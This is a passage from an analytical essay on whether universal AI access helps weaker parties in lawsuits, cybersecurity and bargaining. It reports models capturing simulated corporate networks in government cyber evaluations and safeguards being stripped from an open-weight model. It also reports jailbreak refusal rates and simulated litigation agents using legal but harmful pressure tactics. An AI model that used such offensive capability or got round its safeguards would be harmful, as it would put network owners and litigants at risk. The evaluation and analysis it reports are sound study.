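A steady win rate can also hide a gain, because more people are now suing. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of settlements in cases that ended within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while the settlement rate hardly changed. Some of the people who settled had good claims that they couldn't have brought before. Others may have received money only because the defendant wanted to avoid the cost of fighting the case.

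Defendants complain about such suits. Attorneys told Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, that homeowners without lawyers are suing the companies that manage their mortgages, using invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Filing a federal suit costs $405. If having a baseless suit dismissed costs the company $5,000, it has reason to settle for any smaller amount, unless it expects the payment to attract more suits. These attorneys probably represent the companies, but the incentive to settle is real. In these cases, cheap AI helps the weaker side but makes the outcome less fair, because people with baseless claims get paid.

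Even with the same model, a lay person may get worse legal help than a lawyer does. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training describe their problems in ambiguous everyday terms, or start from popular misconceptions that the model accepts and builds on. If so, a lay person and a lawyer with the same number of tokens would still not have the same capacity.

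All these outcomes come from cases filed by September 2025, before any of the current free models in ChatGPT and Claude came out. Those models may be better at asking a confused tenant the right questions.

### Mistakes on both sides

Lawyers with well-funded clients make mistakes with AI too. Lawyers defending the insurer State Farm against a former Los Angeles homeowner admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). The homeowner's lawyers had caught the fake cases. By April 2026, Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalized people for AI errors, about 800 of them in the US (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). In one US case, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700.

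The two sides don't have equal resources for catching such errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI can find false citations in legal briefs. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its alarms were false. It also needed about 15 steps to check each excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that checking is harder for people who can't pay for a commercial legal database. The homeowner suing State Farm had lawyers to check citations, but a tenant without a lawyer might believe a landlord's false ones.

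### Why cheaper drafting may not cut legal bills

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, identify three obstacles that could keep better AI from making justice cheaper. Rules against practicing law without a license may keep some AI services from consumers. Judges and lawyers can only read and decide so fast. And when both sides of a lawsuit adopt a tool that makes them more productive, each does more work to keep up, so neither gets a better result for less money.

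This last argument matches the earlier result that, after equal price cuts, each side spent as much as before and the odds stayed the same.

Curl and colleagues support the argument with the history of discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents from the other. Digital records could have made discovery cheaper, but they greatly increased the number of documents, and parties used the volume to impose greater burdens on their opponents.

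Discovery can be more wasteful than Tullock's formula suggests, because in the formula each side pays only for its own effort. A lawyer can spend ten minutes writing a demand for every email on a subject, and the opponent may need weeks to comply. When AI makes demands quicker to write, a party can raise its opponent's costs with little change in its own.

The federal data are consistent with the prediction that cheaper drafting leads to more of it. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record what the parties and the court file in a case. The average number in a case's first six months rose from 18.2 to 22.5 where both sides had lawyers, and from 16.9 to 23.3 where at least one side did not. If the parties' bills stayed the same, as Tullock's formula implies, the rise in cases with lawyers on both sides would mean that each entry had become about a fifth cheaper to produce.

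Shah and Levy warn of an arms race between litigants. But their figures don't show who filed what, and the entries include judges' orders, so some of the rise may come from courts dealing with inexperienced filers. Their data therefore support Curl and colleagues on the amount of work, but they did not measure what the parties paid.

The argument also assumes that AI makes legal work cheaper by the same proportion for both sides, which isn't true for someone who had no lawyer before. Suppose a landlord's cost of legal work halves and the tenant's falls to a tenth. If both have the same stake and can spend what they like, the tenant's odds of winning rise fivefold at r = 1 and by about half at r = 0.25. The federal win rates show no such gain, though an influx of weaker cases could be hiding it.

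### Procedure as a weapon

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a court to test whether AI would find ways to wear down an opponent without breaking any rules. A plaintiff and a defendant choose from 13 kinds of action, such as requesting documents, filing motions and offering to settle. A program applies the rules of procedure, and a set of probabilities stands in for the judge.

Badhe compared four players: a fixed script, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o guided by a simple learning rule, and an agent trained by trial and error. Each received a score for procedural pressure, which rises when a player drives up the opponent's costs, burdens the opponent's calendar or pushes for a settlement with a weak case. The simulation produced several legal but harmful tactics, including repeated, moderate requests for documents that steadily raised the opponent's fees.

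The players that used the most pressure won the least. The script scored about 24 for pressure and won 25% of the time, counting a settlement as half a win. GPT-4o scored about 11 and won 43%. GPT-4o with the learning rule and the trained agent each scored about 1, and they won 57% and 74%. So a party can make a lawsuit miserable for its opponent without improving its own chance of a favorable ruling. It may still benefit, because an opponent who can't bear the pressure may settle.

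The simulation is weak evidence about what AI would do in a real court. Badhe used no court data, and the design encouraged these tactics. The trained agent was rewarded for burdening its opponent, and the prompt for GPT-4o described an adversarial strategist and gave delay as an example of a good move. Stricter sanctions did not reduce the pressure in the paper's test, although Badhe writes that they did. The average score was 24.6 when the simulated judge was least inclined to punish and 25.7 when it was most inclined.

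### When the judge's time is scarce

Lawsuits also depend on judges, whose time stays scarce even as AI gets cheaper. The federal judiciary's interim guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, according to Shah and Levy, and only Congress can add more permanent federal judges. Some state judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning, according to Stanford conference panelists cited in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

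Who benefits from the scarcity of judges' time depends on how they divide it. If a judge has ten hours for a case and gives every page equal time, a party that files 900 pages against its opponent's 100 gets nine of those hours. This is Tullock's lottery with pages as tickets, and AI makes extra pages almost free to produce. The side with more AI tokens can flood the court, although a judge bored by its filings may not be persuaded by them.

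If the judge instead gives each side five hours of attention, extra pages don't help a party and may hide its best point. The advantage goes to the side that can find its strongest argument and cut everything else. Extra drafts help a richer party only if its AI can tell which is best, and a tenant with one clear defense may need only a page. Rationing the judge's time therefore reduces how much a party can usefully spend.

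Flooding the opponent with documents may also work less well than it used to. At one page a minute, a lawyer needs nearly 1,700 hours to read 100,000 pages, which costs almost $490,000 at $292 an hour, the average rate Arbel cites in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*. If a page is about 500 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read them all once for $100 at list price. The same reading would take half a week's allowance on Muse's free tier and between 8 and 28 months' allowance on Claude's, based on the earlier estimate of Claude's free allowance. A real review needs several passes and a person to check the results, but a party that can spend a few hundred dollars now has some defense against this tactic.

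Judges have no such relief from fake citations, because someone at the court has to look up each one. A federal court in Indiana called this work an "enormous waste of judicial resources", according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

Federal courts don't seem to have slowed down so far. Between 2022 and mid-2025, docket entries per court in cases involving someone without a lawyer rose to more than two and a half times their earlier average, but about the same share of those cases ended within six months as before the pandemic. In state courts, new civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Court researchers did not know whether AI was responsible. Contract disputes, which include many debt claims, drove the increase, so some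 of it may have come from companies rather than people without lawyers.

Arbel expects courts to respond to a flood of cases by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats", the procedural and substantive rules that control how many cases get through. Judges might demand more evidence at the start of a case or dismiss more harms as too small to matter. People who could finally get into court would then have fewer rights there. The funding bodies discussed earlier do much the same when they raise their standards because AI has made good proposals easy to write.

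Higher standards would probably hurt people without lawyers most. Federal judges now read their filings charitably and often overlook technical defects, which takes time. A judge with twice as many such filings may have to stop doing this. The volume of bad claims would then hurt people with good ones, even those who used AI carefully.

### The best-equipped lawyers

AI adds to advantages that repeat players at the top of the legal profession already have. Neal Katyal, who has argued 54 cases before the US Supreme Court, said in a TED talk that he prepared for a 2026 tariff case with a custom system from Harvey, a legal AI company. The system had learned from every question the Justices asked at oral argument in 25 years. Katyal credits it with predicting an argument that won over Chief Justice Roberts.

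TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* suggests that Katyal may have overstated AI's role, and that winning one case proves little. It also raises the concern that the Court could be at a disadvantage. Private lawyers can experiment freely, large firms can spread the cost of a system over many clients, and advocates can study decades of a Justice's questions, while the Justices have far less to study about each advocate.

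The data behind Katyal's system are public, however. At about 70 cases a year, there are about 1,750 transcripts from 25 years of arguments. If each is 15,000 tokens long, Sonnet 5.5 could read them all for about $50. Building a system that makes good predictions from them costs much more, but a solo lawyer could now attempt a rough version. A firm's own files are harder to match, because opponents can't buy its record of which arguments led to low settlements before which judges. The gap in private data may therefore last longer than the gap in models.

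### Where one side has no help at all

Zuckerberg's claim is most plausible for people who now face a lawyer without having one themselves. Arbel cites estimates that a common legal dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370, which rules out hiring a lawyer for most disputes about a $1,000 deposit. Legal aid has about one lawyer for every 15,625 people who qualify and turns away 1.8 million people a year. Most of these people will never hire a lawyer at any realistic price, so a free model can help them even if it is worse than a good lawyer.

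Shah and Levy cite trials in writing, customer service, consulting and job search in which AI also often helped weaker workers most, though trials in software development and entrepreneurship did not show this pattern. If the pattern holds in law, AI should narrow the gap between a poor lawyer and a good one using the same model. But those trials measured people's own output, while the result of a lawsuit also depends on the opponent, whose brief may have improved too.

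Debt collection is the hardest test of universal access to AI. Free AI could keep a defendant from losing by default, but only if the defendant asks for help. The same tools make it cheaper for collectors to file more suits. If defendants don't respond, universal access helps only the collectors.

Federal figures don't show AI bringing more self-represented defendants into court. Yearly cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167, but those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. These figures leave out state courts, which hear most debt and eviction cases. The Stanford study provides no evidence about defendants there either, because it excluded debt cases and examined only complaints, which plaintiffs write.

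AI could also help these defendants if the court used it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, defects in the claim should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. When people reviewed such cases with an AI assistant that cited its sources, they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The largest gains came on legal requirements that involve searching many documents. This check would help even defendants who never opened the letter from the court, and the collector couldn't cancel out the benefit by spending more on AI.

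## Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Unlike a lawsuit, a cybersecurity contest has no fixed set of opponents, no judge and no end. A company must close every weakness, because an intruder needs only one. But the company has an advantage that litigants lack: when it repairs a flaw, it stops every attacker who would have used it. If the flaw is in a widely used program, the repair protects everyone who installs it. Whether universal access to AI makes systems safer, as Zuckerberg expects, depends on whether this advantage outweighs the intruder's.

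### One weakness is enough

Suppose a clinic has 100 possible ways in, from its booking website to an old laptop, and each is 99% likely to withstand an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them withstand attack is 37%. Making 50 of them perfectly secure raises that chance to 61%.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, examines how much parties spend on a defense they share. Their safety may depend on their combined effort, on the best single effort or on the weakest one. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain from security, relative to its costs, sets the level of security for everyone. For example, a hospital might stand to lose $10 million and its laundry supplier $50,000, but if an intruder can reach the hospital's network through the supplier, the supplier's spending determines how safe both are. The hospital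 would do better to pay for the supplier's protection than to buy more AI for itself.

When safety depends on combined effort, the party with the most to gain does the work and the others benefit without contributing. Adding parties makes such a system more reliable but makes a weakest-link system less reliable. Cybersecurity has both kinds of system. Connected networks are usually weakest-link systems, but when many companies search the same program for flaws, their efforts add up.

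### How much a defender should spend

The standard rule for security budgets comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company's expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. Each extra dollar of protection lowers that chance by less than the dollar before, so the company should stop when another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. A company with a 40% chance of a $1 million breach should therefore spend at most about $147,000. Other researchers later found curves for which the best budget is higher.

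Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as given, like the risk of a storm. But an attacker can respond to the defence by trying harder or choosing another target, and AI makes that response cheaper.

### Breunig's spending race

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about an Anthropic model. It describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview captured the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never captured the network. The models kept getting further as their token budgets rose to the limit, and AISI expected larger budgets to bring further gains.

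The next day, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig drew the general lesson that to harden a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to "proof of work", the scheme in which Bitcoin miners compete by using computing power. In his view, the side that spends more wins, and cleverness gives no extra advantage.

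AISI had published no price for an attempt, so Breunig estimated $12,500 by multiplying the 100 million tokens by Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million. Input cost only $25 per million, and most of the tokens agents use are input, so the blogger Blake Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, calls the figure "a ceiling, not a bill". AISI later priced full-length runs by Opus 4.6 at about $85 each. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so Crosley puts its attempts at a few hundred dollars each.

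The thesis doesn't depend on the price of tokens, because cheaper tokens help both attackers and defenders. But it draws a conclusion about defense from a test of attack. AISI had put a route through the network for models to find, and nobody was defending the network. The best models got further along the route when they used more tokens, but this doesn't show how much the network's owner would have to spend to close it. AISI itself advised installing updates, controlling access and keeping good logs, all of which cost far less than competing with attackers on token spending.

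A simple model shows when Breunig would be right. Suppose a program has flaws of every difficulty, from some that a model finds after 10,000 tokens on average to others that take a billion or more. The defender searches first, using d tokens, and repairs whatever turns up. An attacker then searches with a tokens and the same AI. If an AI finds a particular flaw at a rate of λ per token, the flaw survives the defender's search with probability e^(−λd), and the attacker finds a surviving flaw with probability 1 − e^(−λa). If flaws are spread evenly across the scale of difficulty, adding up all of them gives the chance that the attacker finds nothing:

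(d / (d + a))ᵏ

k measures how many flaws the program has at each level of difficulty. When k = 1 (about 2.3 flaws for each tenfold increase in difficulty), the contest is Tullock's lottery. A defender who matches the attacker's spending has a 50% chance of winning, and one who spends ten times as much has a 91% chance. With three times as many flaws, k = 3 and those chances fall to 12.5% and 75%. For a 95% chance, the defender must outspend the attacker 19 to one when k = 1 and 58 to one when k = 3. Breunig's rule therefore sets the defender's budget too low in this model, since a defender who spends slightly more than the attacker still loses almost half the time when k = 1 and more often when k = 3.

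### What an attack cost by December 2026

More models soon captured the April network. According to Crosley's account of AISI's reports, a newer version of Mythos Preview captured it in six of ten attempts in May. By late July, four publicly released closed models and one open-weight model, Kimi K3, had done so. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts, if attempts are independent and the network doesn't change.

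AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models captured the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that AISI had spent five months building the network and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer. The table combines these results with the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

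| Model | Network | Captured it | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 32-step network | 3 of 10 | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32-step network | Never | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32-step network | Never | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 32-step network | Never | About $1.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 (median) |
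| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so members of the public using the same models would not get these results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from the technical report. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. AISI left out some recent updates and turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organizations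 use, but it also lacked the old machines and careless staff that make real networks easier to enter.

Zorz also reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. That is less than a third of the model's list price for input, probably because text the model has already read is billed at a much lower rate. On long agent tasks, a budget can therefore buy several times as many tokens as it would at list prices.

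### One search against many attackers

In many contests both sides choose their spending at about the same time, but a software company can search its program for vulnerabilities before release, and attackers then decide whether an attack is worth the effort. This order helps the defender.

Suppose breaking in is worth $20,000 to an attacker, the search works like Tullock's lottery, and the defender has already spent D dollars. The attacker's first dollar buys a 1/D chance of winning $20,000. If D is $20,000 or more, that chance is worth at most $1, so the attacker doesn't start. The next table shows what happens when the defender spends less than that and would lose $100,000 in a breach.

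| Defender spends | Attacker then spends | Chance of a breach | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | $3,750 | 75% | $76,250 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | $55,000 |
| $11,250 | $3,750 | 25% | $36,250 |
| $20,000 | Nothing | 0% | $20,000 |

If the victim stands to lose at least twice what the attacker stands to gain, the defender should spend as much as the break-in is worth to the attacker, whatever tokens cost. Spending that much fully deters the attack. Breunig reached the same conclusion about how much to spend without the formula, writing that "the cost is fixed by the market value of an exploit" (a working attack that uses a flaw). When the loss is exactly twice the gain, the defender should spend half of the possible loss, which is more than the Gordon–Loeb limit of 37%.

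The amount a defender needs to spend searching for vulnerabilities does not depend on the number of attackers. If a hundred criminals each value a break-in at $20,000, one $20,000 search by the defender discourages all of them, because each would have to repeat that search. This is the best argument against the idea that a defender must match its attackers' combined spending.

The reply depends on attackers knowing the odds. If a hundred of them each spend $1,000 anyway, each has less than a 5% chance, but together they spend $100,000 against the defender's $20,000, and the chance that at least one gets in is 83%. Attackers may also share work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same system. If an organization cleans up only part of a break-in, the next attacker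 may therefore have less work to do.

Searching for weaknesses can be very cheap for a defender. In July 2026 AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Crosley reports that one model found a five-step route through the platform for under £150 in tokens, and that the whole project used less than £1,000. The scarce resource was the judgment of AISI's most experienced engineers, who were needed to pick the important findings out of the noise.

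### Pooling the cost in shared software

A security scare in spring 2026 led some programmers to argue that companies should stop relying on shared open-source libraries, the ready-made components inside most software, and have AI agents write private replacements. Breunig disagreed, arguing that if the corporations that depend on a library spend tokens securing it, the library will probably be safer than anything one company could afford to secure alone. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, agreed that tokens spent on a library benefit all its users and make it more valuable.

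Breunig also recognized that attackers will spend more on a library that gives them access to many targets. The deterrence calculation shows that this can cancel the savings from pooling. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same component, and breaking into any one of them is worth $1,000. A company with a private replacement must spend $1,000 to deter attackers. If all 10,000 share the component and an attacker can rob every one of them, the attack is worth $10 million, so the defense must cost $10 million and each company's share is still $1,000.

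In practice an attacker rarely reaches everyone, because victims notice and the maintainers release a repair. If the repair comes after 500 break-ins, the prize is only $500,000, and each company's share falls to $50. Pooling is worthwhile because the same repair can protect many companies, so its value depends on how fast users install repairs.

Defenders have already made large gains. Crosley cites Anthropic's statement that vetted defenders given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

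A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In an Anthropic test that Crosley describes, a researcher gave a small open-weight model the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser. The model produced a working exploit after eight hours, which cost $20.40 at list prices and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time. Users who install the update the same day benefit from the repair, but those who wait a month may be worse off than if nobody had published it.

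Free riding also remains a problem, because each of the 10,000 companies gets the same update whether or not it pays. Varian's result suggests that the few with the most at stake will do most of the work, which may be enough for the Linux kernel but not for a small component that no large company knows it depends on.

### Ceilings on what attackers can buy

As an exception to Breunig's thesis, the race stops if models reach the point where using more tokens finds no more flaws. In the search model, this happens if the program has no flaws beyond a certain difficulty. If the hardest flaw takes 100 million tokens to find on average, a defender who uses 500 million will miss it less than 1% of the time, and an attacker who uses a thousand times as many tokens can find only the flaws the defender missed.

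Nobody knows where that point lies for most programs. A program that its owner keeps changing may never reach it, since new code brings new flaws. Good design should lower it by leaving fewer ways in, but Zero Energy is evidence that careful design alone isn't enough. Security specialists had reviewed its architecture, and the models still found unplanned ways in.

Monitoring a network limits attackers in a different way, because an attacker can lose its access after a failed attempt. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each try. If the network is unmonitored, it can keep trying until it gets in. If the defender detects half of the failed tries and locks the attacker out for good, the attacker gets in only 46% of the time, however many tokens it buys. AISI's simulated networks don't include this risk of being locked out. In an exercise on AISI's own platform, a basic commercial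 alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity and a more advanced one flagged some of it, so monitoring may mainly protect organizations that can pay for a good system.

A mathematical proof would set the firmest limit on what attackers can gain by spending more. Programmers can write down a property, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and prove that the code has this property for every possible input, with a computer checking each step. Using more AI tokens doesn't help an attacker violate a proven property. Such proofs have taken too much work to be practical for almost all software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

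Zuckerberg expects AI to change that. In Meta's essay, he predicts that widely available AI will make systems more secure, and that this will be "definitively true" once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. A proof that a shared library is secure benefits everyone who uses it, as a repair does, and it costs no more when the attackers are richer or more numerous.

A proof, however, covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so a program proved free of memory errors may still show one patient's records to another. Nor does it protect against a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a misconfigured server. Most of the AI-assisted break-ins that worried British officials in late 2026 came through gaps like these.

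### Who can afford to defend

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September 2026 suppliers were releasing software fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes criminals combining attack programs that security testers had built for defensive work with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

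The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers used. It said AI could find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

This is encouraging for a small organization, because it means that the amount of defense it needs is usually limited and small. A firm that installs updates, removes old accounts and checks its settings is safe from most of these attacks, whether or not it can use as many tokens as the attacker. A free account is also enough for such checks. GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer tokens in its median attack on Zero Energy than Muse's free tier allows in a week, although Muse may accomplish less per token. If agents on free accounts could find a small firm's forgotten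 keys with as few tokens as AISI's agents used to search its platform, universal access would help security in the way Zuckerberg describes.

Many organizations have never taken basic security measures, though. The summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Tokens are a small part of the cost of fixing this. AI can tell a clinic that an old machine is unsafe, but the clinic must still buy a new one, and a hospital may have to take equipment out of use to update it.

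Defenders can't hand work to AI as freely as attackers can, according to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. If an attacker's agent crashes a target, the attacker has lost one target out of thousands, but if a hospital's own agent crashes the patient records, it has caused the harm it was meant to prevent. David Chismon, the NCSC official who made the argument, expects AI to favor attackers in the short term because autonomous defense isn't mature enough to rely on.

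Cheap AI also widens the range of victims. If a skilled intruder's time is worth $100 an hour, a 20-hour break-in costs $2,000, and nobody would do it to steal $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $168, the break-in becomes profitable. Equal price cuts left the odds unchanged under Tullock's formula, but here, as in Hirshleifer's version of the contest, they cause fights that would not otherwise have happened. A dental practice that was safe for years because it wasn't worth an expert's attention can lose that protection even if its own defenses don't change.

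Law-abiding defenders can use the same cheap models but not the illegal resellers. If those resellers sell access at a tenth of the list price, a defender needs ten times as much money to buy the same deterrence.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the weakest incentive to pay for defence. Suppose a maintainer would lose $10,000 in time and reputation from a break-in that is worth $1 million to an attacker, because thousands of products contain the code. Deterring the attacker would cost $1 million. A maintainer who considers only their own loss does best to spend $25, and the attacker then gets in more than 99% of the time. These figures are invented, but maintainers do lose less from a break-in than everyone affected loses in total. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, because patients bear part of the harm from a breach and hospitals don't count all of that harm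 when they set their budgets.

### Keeping the strongest models for some

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected makers of critical software access to Mythos Preview, without releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their systems first. In the search model, this lets defenders use tokens for a while before attackers can use any of the same quality.

How long the head start lasts depends on open-weight models, whose makers can't take them back or watch how people use them. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on security tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Crosley reports that on one public test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3's maker released it for download at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.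 An Anthropic team with no experience of the task removed GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards for about $4,400, and other developers published versions without them within days.

Companies also restrict how customers use the strongest models. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed security requests in tests of attempts to get around the rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and can act on a pattern of attempts. It has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

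Zuckerberg opposes holding models back. He argues that giving people security tools is how the "long tail" of systems gets secured, and that restriction leads to centralization. The long tail is the many small programs and networks that no selected company looks after. Selected access helps everyone who uses the operating system or browser that a chosen company repairs, but it doesn't help a clinic secure the booking program its contractor wrote ten years ago, which only an attacker may ever examine. Refusals can also hurt the owners of such systems, because a request to search one's own system for flaws looks much like a request to search someone else's.

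Releasing the strongest models to everyone at once would let the contractor examine that program, but it would give attackers the same model on the same day. The contractor may not do so for months, while attackers who automate their search can start immediately. A few months' delay therefore seems likely to help the long tail, provided the selected companies' repairs reach it. After that, the case for restriction weakens, because attackers can download a model nearly as good while the contractor still lacks the best one.

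### Whose side has more compute

In his essay's section on misuse, Zuckerberg compares AI with weapons. Free people can own things that do harm, but police and armies have more of them. He expects defenders to have a similar lead in compute, and sometimes more advanced models too.

This argument relies on unequal capacity, whereas the courtroom example relied on everyone having an equally good lawyer. The two can be consistent, because in court nobody knows in advance which side deserves to win, so a richer side's advantage is a defect. Almost everyone agrees that a hospital should beat a criminal who wants to lock its records, so we want the defender to have the advantage. But the argument only holds if each defender who faces an attack has the extra compute, which isn't guaranteed even if defenders have more compute in total.

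If 1,000 organizations each spend $10,000 on defense and attackers spread $100,000 evenly among them, the lottery formula predicts about ten break-ins. If instead 100 large organizations spend $91,000 each and the other 900 spend $1,000 each, the defenders' total is still $10 million, a hundred times the attackers' budget. But the attackers now do best to ignore the large organizations and spend about $111 on each small one. The formula then predicts about 90 break-ins, all at the small organizations.

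Extra compute favors a bank over a petty thief, but it also favors a foreign intelligence service over the small engineering firm whose designs it wants. Selling compute to the highest bidder doesn't reliably direct it toward defenders, because bids depend on what the bidder stands to gain or lose. A company that would bear the whole cost of a breach will usually outbid a thief who could sell the stolen data for a fraction of that cost. But a volunteer software maintainer, or a clinic that has already spent its budget on nurses, won't outbid the thief.

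Zuckerberg writes that, beyond market allocation, AI companies should commit engineers to help the government harden critical infrastructure, and should share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that it can find and repair flaws before release. This would give defenders more capacity regardless of what they could pay, and governments could fund such work more widely. But the help he describes goes to critical systems, so a dental practice or a two-person software project would still depend on free tools, on repairs that others publish and on having someone with time to install them.

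## Bargaining, trading and pricing in markets

A buyer and a seller trade because both expect to gain, whereas a hospital gets nothing from dealing with the criminals who attack it. Zuckerberg's third thought experiment, in which prosperity spreads because everyone has superintelligence, relies on these gains from trade.

A sale both creates value and divides it. Suppose you would sell an old bicycle for anything over $40 and a neighbor would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves the two of you $40 better off in total, and the price determines how you split it. At $45, you gain $5 and your neighbor gains $35. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the gains from trade this way and notes that two sensible bargainers can end up with very different shares. If your neighbor would pay only $30, no price suits both of you and the right outcome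 is no deal.

An AI agent might find you a buyer you would never have met, which creates value. It might also negotiate the price up from $45 to $75, which only moves $30 from the buyer to you. Rivals also compete for existing value when they race to reach a price first or adjust their prices in response to each other. Equal capacity matters mainly in these contests over existing value.

### Project Deal

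Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens to people when their AI agents are unequal. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and their owners couldn't intervene.

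Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods. Participants learned which market was real only after rating the results of all four.

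The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
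| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The seller's gain was 22% of the median price ($12) or 13% of the average price ($20.05). In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. People in the real market made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, someone with Haiku would lose about $14 on prices during the week.

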